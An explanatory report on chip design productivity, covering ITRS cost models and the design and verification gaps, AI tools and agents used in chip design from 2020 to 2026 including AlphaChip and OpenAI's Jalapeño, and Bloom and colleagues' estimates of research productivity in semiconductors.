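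Even the slower figure is well above the 20% in SEMATECH's warning, although the two estimates were made only a few years apart. If transistors per chip grew by 40% a year from 1990 to 2001, they rose 40-fold. With productivity up 23-fold, companies would have needed a bit less than twice as many designers per chip. If productivity had grown by 20% a year, it would have risen only sevenfold, and companies would have needed more than five times as many designers per chip.

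No company would have paid the $342 million. With 1990 methods, companies would have made simpler chips or put the same functions into software, so the calculation overstates what they would have lost. ITRS acknowledges this alternative, concluding that without further advances, either design costs would become prohibitive or chips would have "less valuable content".

By 2011 the reference chip was a portable consumer device with 48.9 million gates. Designing it took 41 designer-years. ITRS put the hardware design cost at $25.7 million, compared with $7.7 billion at 1990 productivity. The cost had risen from $15 million, more because each designer-year was 38% more expensive than because the design took eight more of them.

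The 2001 edition of ITRS also set targets of 1.2 million transistors of logic per designer-year in 2001, 13.5 million in 2010 and 117 million in 2016. These were for a team of ten whose time to design a new chip would shrink from twelve months to nine. The planners worked out how productive designers would have to be to use the transistors that factories were expected to deliver, rather than measuring actual productivity. The targets imply a doubling every 27 months on average, with faster growth towards the end, at 3.1-fold between 2013 and 2016 compared with 2.2-fold between 2001 and 2004.

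Even the 2001 starting point of 1.2 million transistors is inconsistent with other figures in the same document. At four transistors per gate, it equals 300,000 gates, more than three times Dataquest's 91,000. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) includes a Japanese working group's estimate that productivity in 1999 was 360,000 gates a year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic. Dataquest's figure for that year was 56,000. Even the lower Japanese figure is more than six times Dataquest's, a difference of more than 2.6 doublings, which is over half of all the growth that Dataquest found between 1990 and 2001.

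### How the industry coped

Foster argued in 2013, based on surveys of chip projects, that the industry "never felt the effects" of the gap. *Part 4* of his Siemens blog series on the 2010 survey reports that the peak number of design engineers on a project had not risen significantly since 2007, although designs had grown. He attributed this to automation and to the reuse of both purchased and in-house blocks. The slides for Foster (2017), *Trends in Functional Verification*, report that demand for design engineers was still growing only slowly by 2016.

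Team size is the right kind of evidence, because teams should have grown a lot if productivity had fallen far behind, but there isn't much data. The comparison begins ten years after SEMATECH's warning, and the paper version of Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* explains that the surveys of 2007, 2010 and 2012 were private and never officially published. A survey of projects also leaves out chips that companies never started because they would have needed too many engineers.

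Ron Collett, whose company Numetrics sold measurements of design productivity, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The rise and fall of productivity* (Collett, 2010), he wrote that productivity was rising in absolute terms but falling relative to design complexity, and falling more steeply than before. He inferred this from the steady growth in team sizes. If productivity had kept up, he argued, teams would have stayed the same size or shrunk, but companies had used larger teams as an "escape hatch".

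Collett's inference is weaker than he made it sound, because a company that wants the same chip in nine months instead of twelve also needs a larger team, even if its engineers are as productive as before. He and Foster may also have counted different people. Foster reported design engineers separately from the verification engineers who check their work, while Collett wrote of design teams as a whole, so both could be right if most of the new hires were doing verification.

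Companies could also fill a chip without designing much of it, by using more memory. A memory array repeats one tiny cell millions of times, and a program called a memory compiler generates the whole array. Of the 20 million transistors on the 2001 reference chip, 8 million were already memory. The ITRS planners modelled a team of ten designers with a year to fill a chip of one square centimetre, assuming that their productivity rose by 42% with each process node. Over five nodes, productivity would grow by a factor of 5.8, while the number of transistors, doubling at each node, would grow by a factor of 32. The team could choose almost any mix of memory and logic in 2001, but by 2016 about 95% of the chip would have to be memory. To keep the freedom they had in 2001, designers would need to double their productivity at every node.

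This was a warning about what might happen, but ITRS later described something similar. In 2011 it wrote that hardware productivity had improved "by filling the silicon with multi-core components and memory", which provided new functions only if somebody wrote more software. Power limits were pushing designers towards multiple cores anyway, so the productivity gap wasn't the only cause.

Some companies attempted less ambitious designs. Blyler (2012) reports in *SoC Costs Cut by Multi-Platform Design* that the industry analyst Gary Smith predicted in 2011 that the average high-end chip would cost slightly over $75 million to design. That was far above the $50 million established companies aimed for and the $25 million investors preferred for start-ups. A year later, Smith found that designers had limited the increase by reusing software and verified blocks, and by using fewer blocks.

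John Chilton of Synopsys, one of the largest suppliers of design software, said in 2006 that the gap between what the market wanted and what the industry could supply was still growing, according to McGrath (2006), *Design productivity can grow by 8X, says Synopsys VP*. Synopsys had a commercial interest in that claim because it sold software to chip designers. Its customers worried less than before about whether a chip would work and more about the time and money it would take to finish.

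Foster was right that the predicted crisis never came. Companies kept producing larger chips without expanding their design teams anything like 18-fold. But his title goes too far, because some companies avoided the crisis by filling the extra space with memory and copied cores, and by leaving things out.

### Verification and software

Reusing a block saves the work of designing it again, but someone still has to check that it works with everything around it. In 2001, ITRS reported that verification engineers outnumbered design engineers two to one on microprocessor projects. Designers also spent a significant amount of their own time on verification, according to Siemens' *Part 6*, from Foster's 2012 survey. If a project has one designer for every two verification engineers, dividing its transistor count by the number of designers makes productivity look three times as high as dividing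 by the number of designers and verification engineers combined. A company could therefore raise its apparent design productivity by moving checking work from its designers to other people.

Verification is hard because each added bit of storage doubles the number of possible states of a circuit. A block with 10 bits can be in 1,024 different states, one with 20 bits in about a million, and one with 40 bits in about a trillion. If the number of bits grows exponentially, the number of states grows as an exponential of an exponential. Foster warned in 2013 that verification effort was growing at this "double exponential" rate, and that the methods that had closed the design gap would not close the verification gap.

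Effort can't literally have grown that way, because verification would soon have needed more engineers than there are people. Engineers test the cases that seem most likely to fail and use formal tools where a full proof is practical, so the number of states limits exhaustive checking but doesn't determine how much work they do. Foster used a far milder assumption in an earlier talk, *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?* (Foster). He supposed that the amount of logic engineers could design doubled every two years, and the amount they could verify every two and a half. After ten years, the first would have grown 32-fold and the second 16-fold, so a company would need twice as many verification engineers per designer. Foster's employer, Mentor Graphics (later part of Siemens), sold verification software and stood to gain from concern about the gap.

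*I created the verification gap* suggests more modest ways to measure it: comparing the number of verification engineers with the number of designers, comparing a project's actual length with its schedule, or counting unplanned "respins", in which a company corrects a finished design and manufactures it again. A company can observe all of these. A project's schedule is hard to predict even from past projects, because verification engineers spend more time debugging than on any other activity, and debugging time varies greatly between projects (Foster, 2021).

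Some of the work that hardware designers avoided also shifted to software developers. Designing four identical cores takes little more effort than designing one, but programmers have to divide the work among them. ITRS estimated that the software for its 2011 reference chip cost $14.1 million and the hardware $25.7 million, and that software had cost more than hardware between 2007 and 2010. These figures cover only software closely tied to the hardware. For embedded systems, where the chip is part of a product such as a car or a phone, ITRS put software at 80% or more of development costs.

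The ITRS group also charted a software version of the original gap. On its chart, demand for software doubles every ten months, while productivity for closely hardware-dependent software doubles only every five years. After ten years at those rates, demand would be up about 4,000-fold and productivity fourfold, so the industry would need a thousand times as many programmers. It did not hire anywhere near that many. "Demand" here means software that someone would like to have, including much that nobody will pay for. The productivity figure is also doubtful, because the same edition's cost model has software productivity rising thirtyfold between 2001 and 2011, which means doubling about every two years.

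### Do more transistors mean more design?

The cost model became a standard slide at conferences and in company presentations. After the 2011 Design Automation Conference, the market research firm Semico reported that several people there had complained that the slide rested on one company's inputs and the costs of one design. Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011) accepts the data as accurate for that case but objects to applying it to the whole industry. A first design at a new process node costs more than a later one, and a chip with every feature at its maximum costs more than an ordinary one. Better data was scarce because companies feared that rivals could use it to work out their manufacturing costs and how low their prices could go. Semico was planning its own research on design costs, so it had a commercial reason to criticize the model.

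Andrew Kahng, a co-chair of the ITRS design group, lists the model as one of three examples of the group's "advocacy and messaging" in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*. Revenues and research funding for design software had stagnated, and the group wanted to quantify the software's value. The model's figures may still be correct, and ITRS published enough of its assumptions for others to repeat the arithmetic. But Kahng also argued, in *Design Cost Modeling and Data Collection Infrastructure*, that the industry needed a standard way to collect data before it could use such a model in practice. His group built software called METRICS to record what design tools and teams did.

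A more basic problem is that transistor count is a poor measure of design output. Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio, take far more effort per transistor than digital logic, and memory takes far less. Numetrics' *Measuring IC and ASIC Design Productivity* (2000) plots the transistor count of finished projects against the person-weeks they took. Transistor count explained only 10.5% of the variation in effort, and many large chips took less work than small ones.

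To address this, Numetrics devised a unit of complexity called the "normalized transistor". It scored each chip on features such as circuit type, timing constraints, layout density and amount of reuse, and weighted each feature by its effect on engineering effort. The new unit explained 52% of the variation. Numetrics attributed the other 48% to differences in skill, tools, leadership and outside events, but some of it must be error in the scores. The method and weights were proprietary, so outsiders could not check how much of the improvement came from fitting the weights to the same projects.

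The Numetrics chart is weaker evidence against the long-run trend than it might seem. Its chips were of roughly the same generation, with up to about 16 million transistors each, and within such a group, differences in the type of circuit can easily hide the effect of size. Those differences can't explain a 300-fold rise over two decades unless the mix of circuits also changed a great deal. The mix did shift towards memory, reused blocks and copied cores, which all raise the transistor count with little new design work. Weighting circuits by complexity could correct for this, but if a new tool makes a type of circuit easier to design and the company lowers its weight to match, the productivity gain disappears from the measure.

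Other measures of output give still larger numbers. Foster's 2017 slides show design productivity rising by five orders of magnitude since 1985. The chart compares the number of electronic engineers with the number of transistors *produced*, so every copy of a chip counts. If a phone maker sells ten times as many phones with the same processor, productivity on this measure rises tenfold without any additional design work.

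Designer-years also undercount the effort behind a chip. They exclude the time of engineers at other companies who designed the processor blocks a team buys, and of the people who wrote its design software. The ITRS cost model covers some of that work through licence fees, which were about $99,000 per engineer in 1990, compared with $182,000 for salary and overheads. The figures for gates per designer-year leave it out entirely. They measure how much circuitry a chip company gets from each of its own designers, which is useful for planning a project, but estimating the returns to all the research behind the growth requires a wider count of effort.

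Even a perfect count of effort would leave open how much the extra circuitry was worth. ITRS cites a rule by Theo Claasen, then chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, that the usefulness of a system grows with the logarithm of its technology:

usefulness = log(technology)

Under this rule, every doubling of the transistor count adds the same amount of usefulness. Going from 1 million transistors to 2 million adds as much as going from 1 billion to 2 billion, even though the second step takes a thousand times as many extra transistors. Exponential growth in transistors therefore gives only linear growth in usefulness. Pollack's square-root rule for cores is less severe, since 300 times the transistors would give about 17 times the performance.

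Claasen's law is a rule of thumb from consumer electronics that fits some uses much better than others. Extra memory does little for someone writing letters, but it may determine whether a large simulation can run at all. The law also doesn't account for new uses that become possible only past some threshold, such as video on a phone. Where it holds, each doubling of the transistor count adds the same amount of usefulness, much as Bloom and colleagues count proportional gains in research. The 2011 reference chip had 16 times as many gates as the 2001 chip, so by Claasen's law it was four equal steps more useful, and it took 24% more designer-years.

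## AI tools and agents in chip design, 2020 to 2026

The ITRS table of design advances ends in 2009. Extending it should show whether AI has started a new run of doublings, but there is no public record since then of circuitry completed per designer-year on comparable chips. The evidence from 2020 onwards consists of research papers, product announcements and a few finished designs.

### AlphaChip and the dispute over block placement

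Google's AlphaChip, first described in 2020, automates one step of chip layout, the placement of macros (large ready-made components, mostly memory arrays). A single block of a TPU, Google's AI chip, can contain hundreds of macros and millions of standard cells. Software had long placed the cells, but engineers still positioned the macros largely by hand, which could take months.

AlphaChip learns to place macros by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, gets a score and adjusts itself to score higher. A neural network puts the macros on a grid one at a time. Conventional software then positions clusters of standard cells around them, and a formula scores the result on estimated wire length, wire crowding and cell density. Measuring a layout's true quality takes hours of further processing, so the network trains on this quick estimate instead. Google also trained it on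 earlier TPU blocks so that it would not start each new block from scratch.

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, speed and area. In 2024 Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts for three TPU products reduced wire length by an average of 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% compared with its own engineers' layouts.

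Andrew Kahng later withdrew his favourable commentary accompanying the *Nature* paper. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), his group rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it on public designs. They found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial placement tool, a step the paper had not described. Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and mostly keeps the improvements, often scored better than Google's method. Human experts and a commercial tool from Cadence, one of the three big suppliers of design software, usually produced better layouts than Google's method. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at Synopsys, reviewed the evidence separately and argued that Google had compared its method with weak alternatives and withheld data that others needed to check the method.

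In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean objected that Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used half as many graphics chips and a twentieth as many processes to gather trial layouts, and stopped before the network had finished learning. They also reported that removing the starting positions made no real difference, and pointed out that Markov's employer sold competing tools. *Nature* investigated, let the original paper stand and published an addendum with more detail.

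The missing training is a serious objection, since learning from earlier blocks was the paper's main idea. However, Google had not released a trained network when Kahng's group did its tests. Outsiders can't examine the TPU blocks used for the original results, so the dispute is hard to settle. Even if Google is right on every point, AlphaChip sped up only one step of the layout and shortened the wires by a few per cent.

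### Agents that run the design software

The AI tools of 2026 are agents, language models that can run other programs and act on the results, and they cover much more of the design process. An agent can read a specification, write RTL code and a test bench, run a simulator, check the log for errors and change the code until the tests pass. Later in the process it can run synthesis, placement and routing, find signals that arrive too late for the clock, and change the RTL or the tool's settings.

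Synopsys calls its version of this technology AgentEngineer. Its Autopilot platform, announced in September 2026, has seven specialised agents that work alongside a customer's own models and agents. Synopsys planned to make the platform generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026). Synopsys is also working with OpenAI on a model that is meant to operate Synopsys's tools directly and revise designs for power, speed and area, according to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview of the field from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

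Cadence's ChipStack agent writes RTL and test benches, plans and runs the tests, and tries to fix any failures. A Siemens toolkit released in February 2026 connects general coding agents such as Claude Code to Siemens' verification software, so an engineer can use one agent for RTL, test planning and debugging.

Older tools still check the work of all three companies' agents, according to *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026). Simulators and formal tools check the circuit's function, timing software checks that every signal arrives within a clock cycle, and other programs compare the finished layout with the circuit and with the factory's rules. These programs apply fixed rules, and chip companies have decades of experience of where they can be trusted. An agent can run these checks all night, but its confidence in its own work can't replace them.

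An independent check matters most when the same system writes both the design and the tests. If an agent misreads the specification, it may build the same mistake into both, and the flawed design will then pass. This is a reason for caution about Cognichip, a start-up that launched its own chip-design models in September 2026. Its chief product officer, Stelios Diamantidis, described the system as "self-verified" in Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. He said engineers would do the designing while the system carried out the tasks and verified them. The company has more than ten million training samples, some of them synthetic, but that figure doesn't measure how often the system's checks miss a bug.

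Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up founded by AlphaChip's creators, raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. ChipAgents, another start-up, sells agents that work with a customer's existing tools. It reported in July that more than 120 semiconductor companies, including its investors Micron and MediaTek, had deployed its product.

Deployment can mean a small trial, though. In a typical one, according to Huxiu, fewer than ten engineers share four or five licences, and the customer watches the results for 12 to 18 months before deciding whether to expand. A customer who began such a trial in September 2026 would decide in late 2027 at the earliest.

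The biggest claims come from vendors. Ankur Gupta of Siemens told reporters in Seoul in August 2026 that AI could cut design time by as much as tenfold, according to Design & Reuse's *Siemens EDA Says AI Can Cut Chip Design Time*. That figure is an upper limit, so it is a poor guide to the average project. Productivity measures should also include the cost of the agents. Huxiu cites an interview with an expert who said Analog Devices pays ChipAgents $5 million a year plus usage fees, which the expert expected to rise to around $20 million. That would be about what the company spends with one of the large EDA suppliers. If those fees replace designers' salaries, circuits per designer will rise much faster than circuits per dollar.

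### Processors designed by agents

Research papers give more detail than the product launches. The clearest case is *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), which describes an agent of the same name from the start-up Verkor. The agent received a 219-word list of requirements for a small processor core that runs RISC-V, an open instruction set, and produced a finished layout twelve hours later with no further human input.

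The agent first wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then built and tested each module. Next it ran whole programs on both the simulated processor and Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and traced any difference to its cause. In one case the processor was still executing instructions that a jump should have skipped. Because Spike is independent of the agent, comparing the processor with it is a stronger test than one the agent wrote entirely by itself. Once the core worked, the agent reorganised it to run faster and repeated the layout.

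Verkor's core ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, short of the 1.6 requested, and scored about as well on a standard benchmark as an Intel Celeron from 2011. It measures 2,809 square micrometres without its cache memory, so about 290,000 of them would fit in the area of Nvidia's H100, which is 814 square millimetres. Verkor used a research design kit that imitates a 7-nanometre process but doesn't belong to any factory, and nobody has manufactured the core. The team estimates that a production-ready design would still need five to ten experts, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum report.

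The agent sometimes treated Verilog, the language it used for RTL, like ordinary software that runs line by line, even though Verilog describes circuits that all operate at once. At one point it reasoned that fewer lines of dependent code would mean a shorter delay on the chip, an error that the timing reports exposed. The brief also had to limit clock cycles per instruction, because without that limit the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor.

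Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an improved version that used models released in April 2026. Engineers gave it a page of instructions, the papers describing the algorithm and some existing software, and in 80 hours it designed an accelerator for part of the work of running a language model. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units and would occupy an estimated 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process. Part of that area is due to duplication, since the design has eight identical pipelines. With one pipeline, it takes about 2 square millimetres.

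Tokens (the text that the models read and write) cost 12 times as much for the larger design as for the first processor. Verkor gives no dollar figure for either, so outsiders cannot compare the cost with an engineer's salary. Checking the design and meeting the clock speed took the largest shares of the cost, much as they do for human teams. The simulation servers could run all 36 layers of the test model only on a very short text. Krishna and colleagues named human review as the main bottleneck.

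Other groups have built processors with more human help. Mohammed (2025), in *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, had an agent divide a 32-bit processor into parts and write the code and tests for each, while an engineer guided the debugging. In November 2026 OpenAI described using its models to improve existing RISC-V cores and to design one from a specification. Some AI-designed processors have also been manufactured. In 2023 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported one, a RISC-V processor that ran Linux and performed about as well as an Intel 486. Their system, which learned from examples of inputs and outputs and was not a language model, generated the logic in five hours.

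These papers show that agents can now take a small design through the whole process. None measures how much faster a commercial team finishes a commercial chip with agents.

### What the nine months of Jalapeño cover

The best evidence on that question is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom for inference (running trained AI models). OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the project had gone from "initial design" to tape-out in nine months. The company believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip made for a specific use.

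At the Hot Chips conference in August, OpenAI's engineers specified that the nine months ran from the first RTL and that the architecture concept dated from late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, the chip analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count from the first hiring in mid-2024 and date tape-out to November 2025.

| Starting point | Approximate date | Months to tape-out |
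|---|---|---|
| First hiring | Mid-2024 | 16 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 | 11–13 |
| First RTL | February 2025 | 9 |

Jalapeño's schedule is usually compared with 18 to 24 months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes that as a fast schedule for taking an advanced accelerator from concept to tape-out, including architecture, RTL, verification, timing, physical design and packaging. Because that schedule starts at concept, the fair comparison is with Jalapeño's 11 to 13 months from concept, a saving of 28% to 54%. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved typical timelines, which is near the top of that range.

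AI clearly did some of the design work on OpenAI's Jalapeño chip. The company's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) credits AI with exploring alternative implementations, shortening the design and verification cycle, and improving the arithmetic circuits. Richard Ho, who leads the hardware programme, has described starting hundreds of agents to work overnight on verification, timing and area, while other agents read the logs and adjusted the tools. The team made major changes to the design up to the day it froze the RTL.

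The measured gains are smaller for larger parts of the chip. OpenAI's engineers reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline on one multiplication circuit. The matrix engine, which multiplies grids of numbers, shrank by 10%, and the units that apply one operation to many numbers at once shrank by 8%. OpenAI has not published a figure for the whole chip.

People and existing technology also contributed a great deal. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design and Broadcom contributed connectivity and other expertise. Broadcom also turned the design into a physical chip, using packaging methods it had developed over a decade, largely on Google's TPUs. *OpenAI曝出第一颗芯片叫“辣椒”* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that Ho had spent nearly nine years at Google, where several TPU projects worked on the first attempt.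 Starting from scratch also helped, because the team didn't have to support older software.

Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. Futurum Group expects that the schedule would be closer to the norm without OpenAI's knowledge of its own workloads, Broadcom's technology or the agents. Nobody can say how many months each of these factors saved, because this was OpenAI's first chip and there is no earlier one to compare it with. The AI help came from 2025 models, since the chip taped out before the agents of 2026 existed, and newer models may already do better.

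### Why ten times faster can mean 45% shorter

A large speed-up in some steps can still leave most of a schedule in place. For example, if a chip takes 24 months and AI makes half of the work ten times faster, that half shrinks from 12 months to 1.2, and the total falls by 45% to 13.2 months.

RTL design and verification probably take about half of a chip project's schedule. Experts interviewed for Huxiu's overview put them at 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. ChipAgents gives a much higher figure, 85%, but that is a share of engineers' time. Speeding up 85% of the work tenfold would cut the total by 76.5%. That could be a fair estimate of the labour saved, but far too high for the time saved on the schedule, because engineers often wait for software to finish. A change that looks good after synthesis may turn out badly after placement and routing, and finding out can take days.

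A 45% cut in time makes the process 1.8 times as fast, or 0.86 of a doubling. That is a little more than the 0.5 to 0.7 doublings that ITRS credited to most of the earlier software advances. If the team stays the same size and the design is no simpler, design productivity rises by the same factor.

Making the same steps ten times faster again would cut them from 1.2 months to 0.12, but the total would fall only from 13.2 months to 12.12, a further 8%. To double the overall speed again, AI would have to shorten the other 12 months of work. This could happen, since agents are spreading to more parts of the process, but one large speed-up is not evidence that others will follow at regular intervals.

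### What happens after tape-out

A chip is also far from a finished product at tape-out. The factory needs a set of masks, the templates from which it prints each layer. Krishna and colleagues estimate that a set costs over $30 million at the 2-nanometre node. Manufacturing takes months. Engineers then test the first chips and write software for them, and they often have to correct the design and manufacture it again.

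The first samples of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip were running AI models in the lab by June 2026, seven months after tape-out. By August, a revised version with about 25% better performance per watt was in the factory, and OpenAI was still checking that the chip was ready for production. OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027.

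The programme runs about 41 months from the first hiring to the end of 2027, and the nine months from RTL to tape-out are 22% of that. If that stage had taken 18 months, the whole programme would have taken 50, so halving the stage shortened the programme by 18%.

AI can help with some of the later work, especially the software, though coding agents can't speed up the printing of a chip's layers at the factory. OpenAI used its Codex coding agent to get good performance on Jalapeño from three models that were not in the chip's original production plan, which took two months. The AI-written code for selected parts of one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts.

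### Is there a doubling time yet?

No public data series is long enough to show a doubling trend. The closest evidence comes from Verkor, which reports that its second agent could handle tasks 80 times as large as its first (from December 2025). That is 6.3 doublings in about five months, or one every 24 days. If that rate continued for another year, Verkor's agent would handle tasks more than 30,000 times as large as the second agent's. But the rate is based on two data points from one company, for two very different designs, and it does not measure the number of engineers needed to turn either design into a product.

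The older results can't extend the series because they measure different things. AlphaChip's gains are in wire length, the processor papers report hours of computing, and Jalapeño's schedule is given in months. A useful series would need comparable chips from the same kind of team, with a full count of the engineers, the purchased design blocks and the money spent on AI.

OpenAI may eventually have a partial series of tape-outs to compare. Its second-generation chip was deep in development in August 2026, and a third was taking shape. Three tape-outs would give only two intervals, and both would mix the effect of better AI with that of a more experienced team.

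## How much research each doubling of chip density has needed

Bloom and colleagues tried to count nearly all the work behind new chips, of which designer-years and tape-out schedules cover only part. They added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment around the world from 1971 to 2014. For conglomerates such as IBM, Toshiba and Samsung, which also did research on many other things, they used patents to estimate the share spent on semiconductors.

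They then divided each year's total by a wage, the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, to get an "effective" number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold over the 43 years.

They measured output by growth in the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed was 35% every year. Because the number of researchers rose 18-fold while that growth rate stayed constant, research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and transistor counts would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

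### Five doublings of transistors for one of research

The same two growth rates give the returns to research effort:

r = 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5.1

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Growth of 35% a year for 43 years is nearly 22 doublings in the number of transistors, and an 18-fold increase in research effort is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five transistor doublings.

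In the research equation, with λ at 1, β is 1 ÷ 5.1, or 0.19. Bloom and colleagues list it as 0.2 in their table because they divide a rounded 7 by 35. When they set λ to 0.75, research productivity falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which lowers β to 0.15. But r, calculated as a ratio of growth rates, is still about 5.

With β at 0.19, each doubling of chip density made the next one about 14% harder, so a team needed 14% more researchers to achieve it in the same two years. Chips went through five doublings a decade, and five increases of 14% nearly double the workforce. Research productivity in chips fell steeply per year because doublings were so frequent, even though each one reduced it only slightly.

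Other fields did far worse per doubling. The last column assumes λ = 1, and the crop figures count only research on seeds.

| Field | Change in research productivity per year | β | r = 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed US companies, over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
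| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

For the whole economy, output means total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Research productivity fell more slowly there than in chips, even though a β of 3.4 means that each doubling needs about ten times as much research as the one before. The decline was slower because total factor productivity grows slowly. At 1.5% a year, it takes 46 years to double.

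The crop figures are less reliable because yields only about doubled between 1960 and 2015, so the estimate for corn comes from roughly one doubling, while the one for chips averages over nearly 22. The crop estimates also depend on what counts as research. Including work on weedkillers and pesticides lowers corn's β to 4.5, and research productivity in cotton then rises by 1.3% a year instead of falling.

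Bloom and colleagues give no β for new drugs because they count approvals instead of measuring growth. Research effort in the drug industry rose ninefold from 1970. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and were down fivefold overall by 2014.

Bloom and colleagues argue that companies invested heavily in chip research, even though its productivity was falling fast, because nearly every industry uses computers and demand for better chips grew fast enough to make the research worthwhile. The extra research then brought chips more quickly to the point where further improvements were harder to make. They also say that research grew faster in chips than anywhere else in the economy, but their own tables contradict this, showing that research on corn and soybean seeds grew by almost 8% a year.

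### How 78-fold became 18-fold

In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort had increased 78-fold ("more than 75 times" in the abstract). They had revised the figure to 18-fold by that September, and they kept it in the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

The draft relied on company accounts alone. It left out AT&T, IBM and most of the big American, European and Japanese conglomerates because their accounts didn't show how much of their research was on chips. It counted a fixed 21% of Motorola's research and 50% of Texas Instruments'. Bloom and colleagues wrote that they were working on patent data to fill the gap, and the later version used that data.

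Those large companies did much of the world's chip research in 1971, so including them raised the starting point. Intel's share of the 1971 total fell from 2.7% in the draft to 0.4% in the later version. If Intel's own figure didn't change, the 1971 total grew six- or sevenfold. The 2014 total rose much less.

The table converts several of the counts from both versions into r.

| Whose research counts | Increase in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
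|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft, January 2017** | | | |
| Main estimate | 78-fold | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Same chip companies, no equipment makers | 25-fold | 7.5% | 4.7 |
| Intel only | 1,265-fold | 16.6% | 2.1 |
| **Later version** | | | |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Semiconductor share of every company's research | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
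| Intel only, semiconductor share | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

Adding equipment makers to the draft's count tripled the increase. They probably belong in the count, because if chip makers once built their own tools and later bought them from specialists, counting only chip makers would miss research that had moved to another company.

A narrow count can mislead, as the Intel rows show. Intel was three years old in 1971, so its growth from almost nothing is a poor measure of how much harder it had become to improve chips.

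The increase in research effort varies more than 150-fold across these rows, but r ranges only from 2.1 to 7.3. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, it depends on the logarithm of the increase, so even large errors in counting researchers change it only modestly. r would be as low as 1 only if research effort had grown as fast as transistor counts, or about three-million-fold.

### Which researchers were working on density

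Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021), which includes a reply from Bloom and colleagues. The critics point out that Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia, with a combined 102,000 effective researchers, were among the five largest contributors to the 2014 total. All three design chips and pay other companies to make them, so they do little research on manufacturing.

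Guzey and colleagues also print a letter from a former employee of two companies in the data. The former employee explains that most of the industry's research goes into products such as sensors, radio chips and power supplies, which use their own manufacturing processes and gain little from higher density.

Whether to include chip designers in the research count depends on the output being measured. Bloom and colleagues write of chip "density", but they count transistors per processor, which also rises when the processor gets bigger. Factories and their suppliers do most of the work of packing transistors more tightly. Producing a processor with more transistors also takes designers, though this is a better reason to include Nvidia than to include a maker of radio chips.

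The blog Nintil tested the stricter definition by counting only TSMC and the equipment makers, from 1995 to 2015. Their research spending rose 15.6-fold. Graduate incomes rose from $48,450 to $92,898, or 1.9-fold, so the effective number of researchers rose 8.1-fold. (Dividing by consumer prices, which rose 55.5%, would make it tenfold.)

Nintil treats this as a match for the eightfold increase in the paper's narrowest estimate and concludes that the result stands. But the match is a coincidence, because the paper's increase took 43 years and Nintil's took 20. By Nintil's count, effort grew 10.5% a year, which gives an r of 3.3. This r may be too low, because TSMC was a young company in 1995 and was taking over work that other chip makers had done themselves.

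Research can also become less productive for reasons specific to one company. Nintil found that Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors improved much more over the following years. The comparison favors AMD because it could learn from Intel and has TSMC make its chips. Still, it suggests that the fall in research productivity came partly from how Intel spent its money and partly from harder problems.

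### Talent, equipment and other hidden inputs

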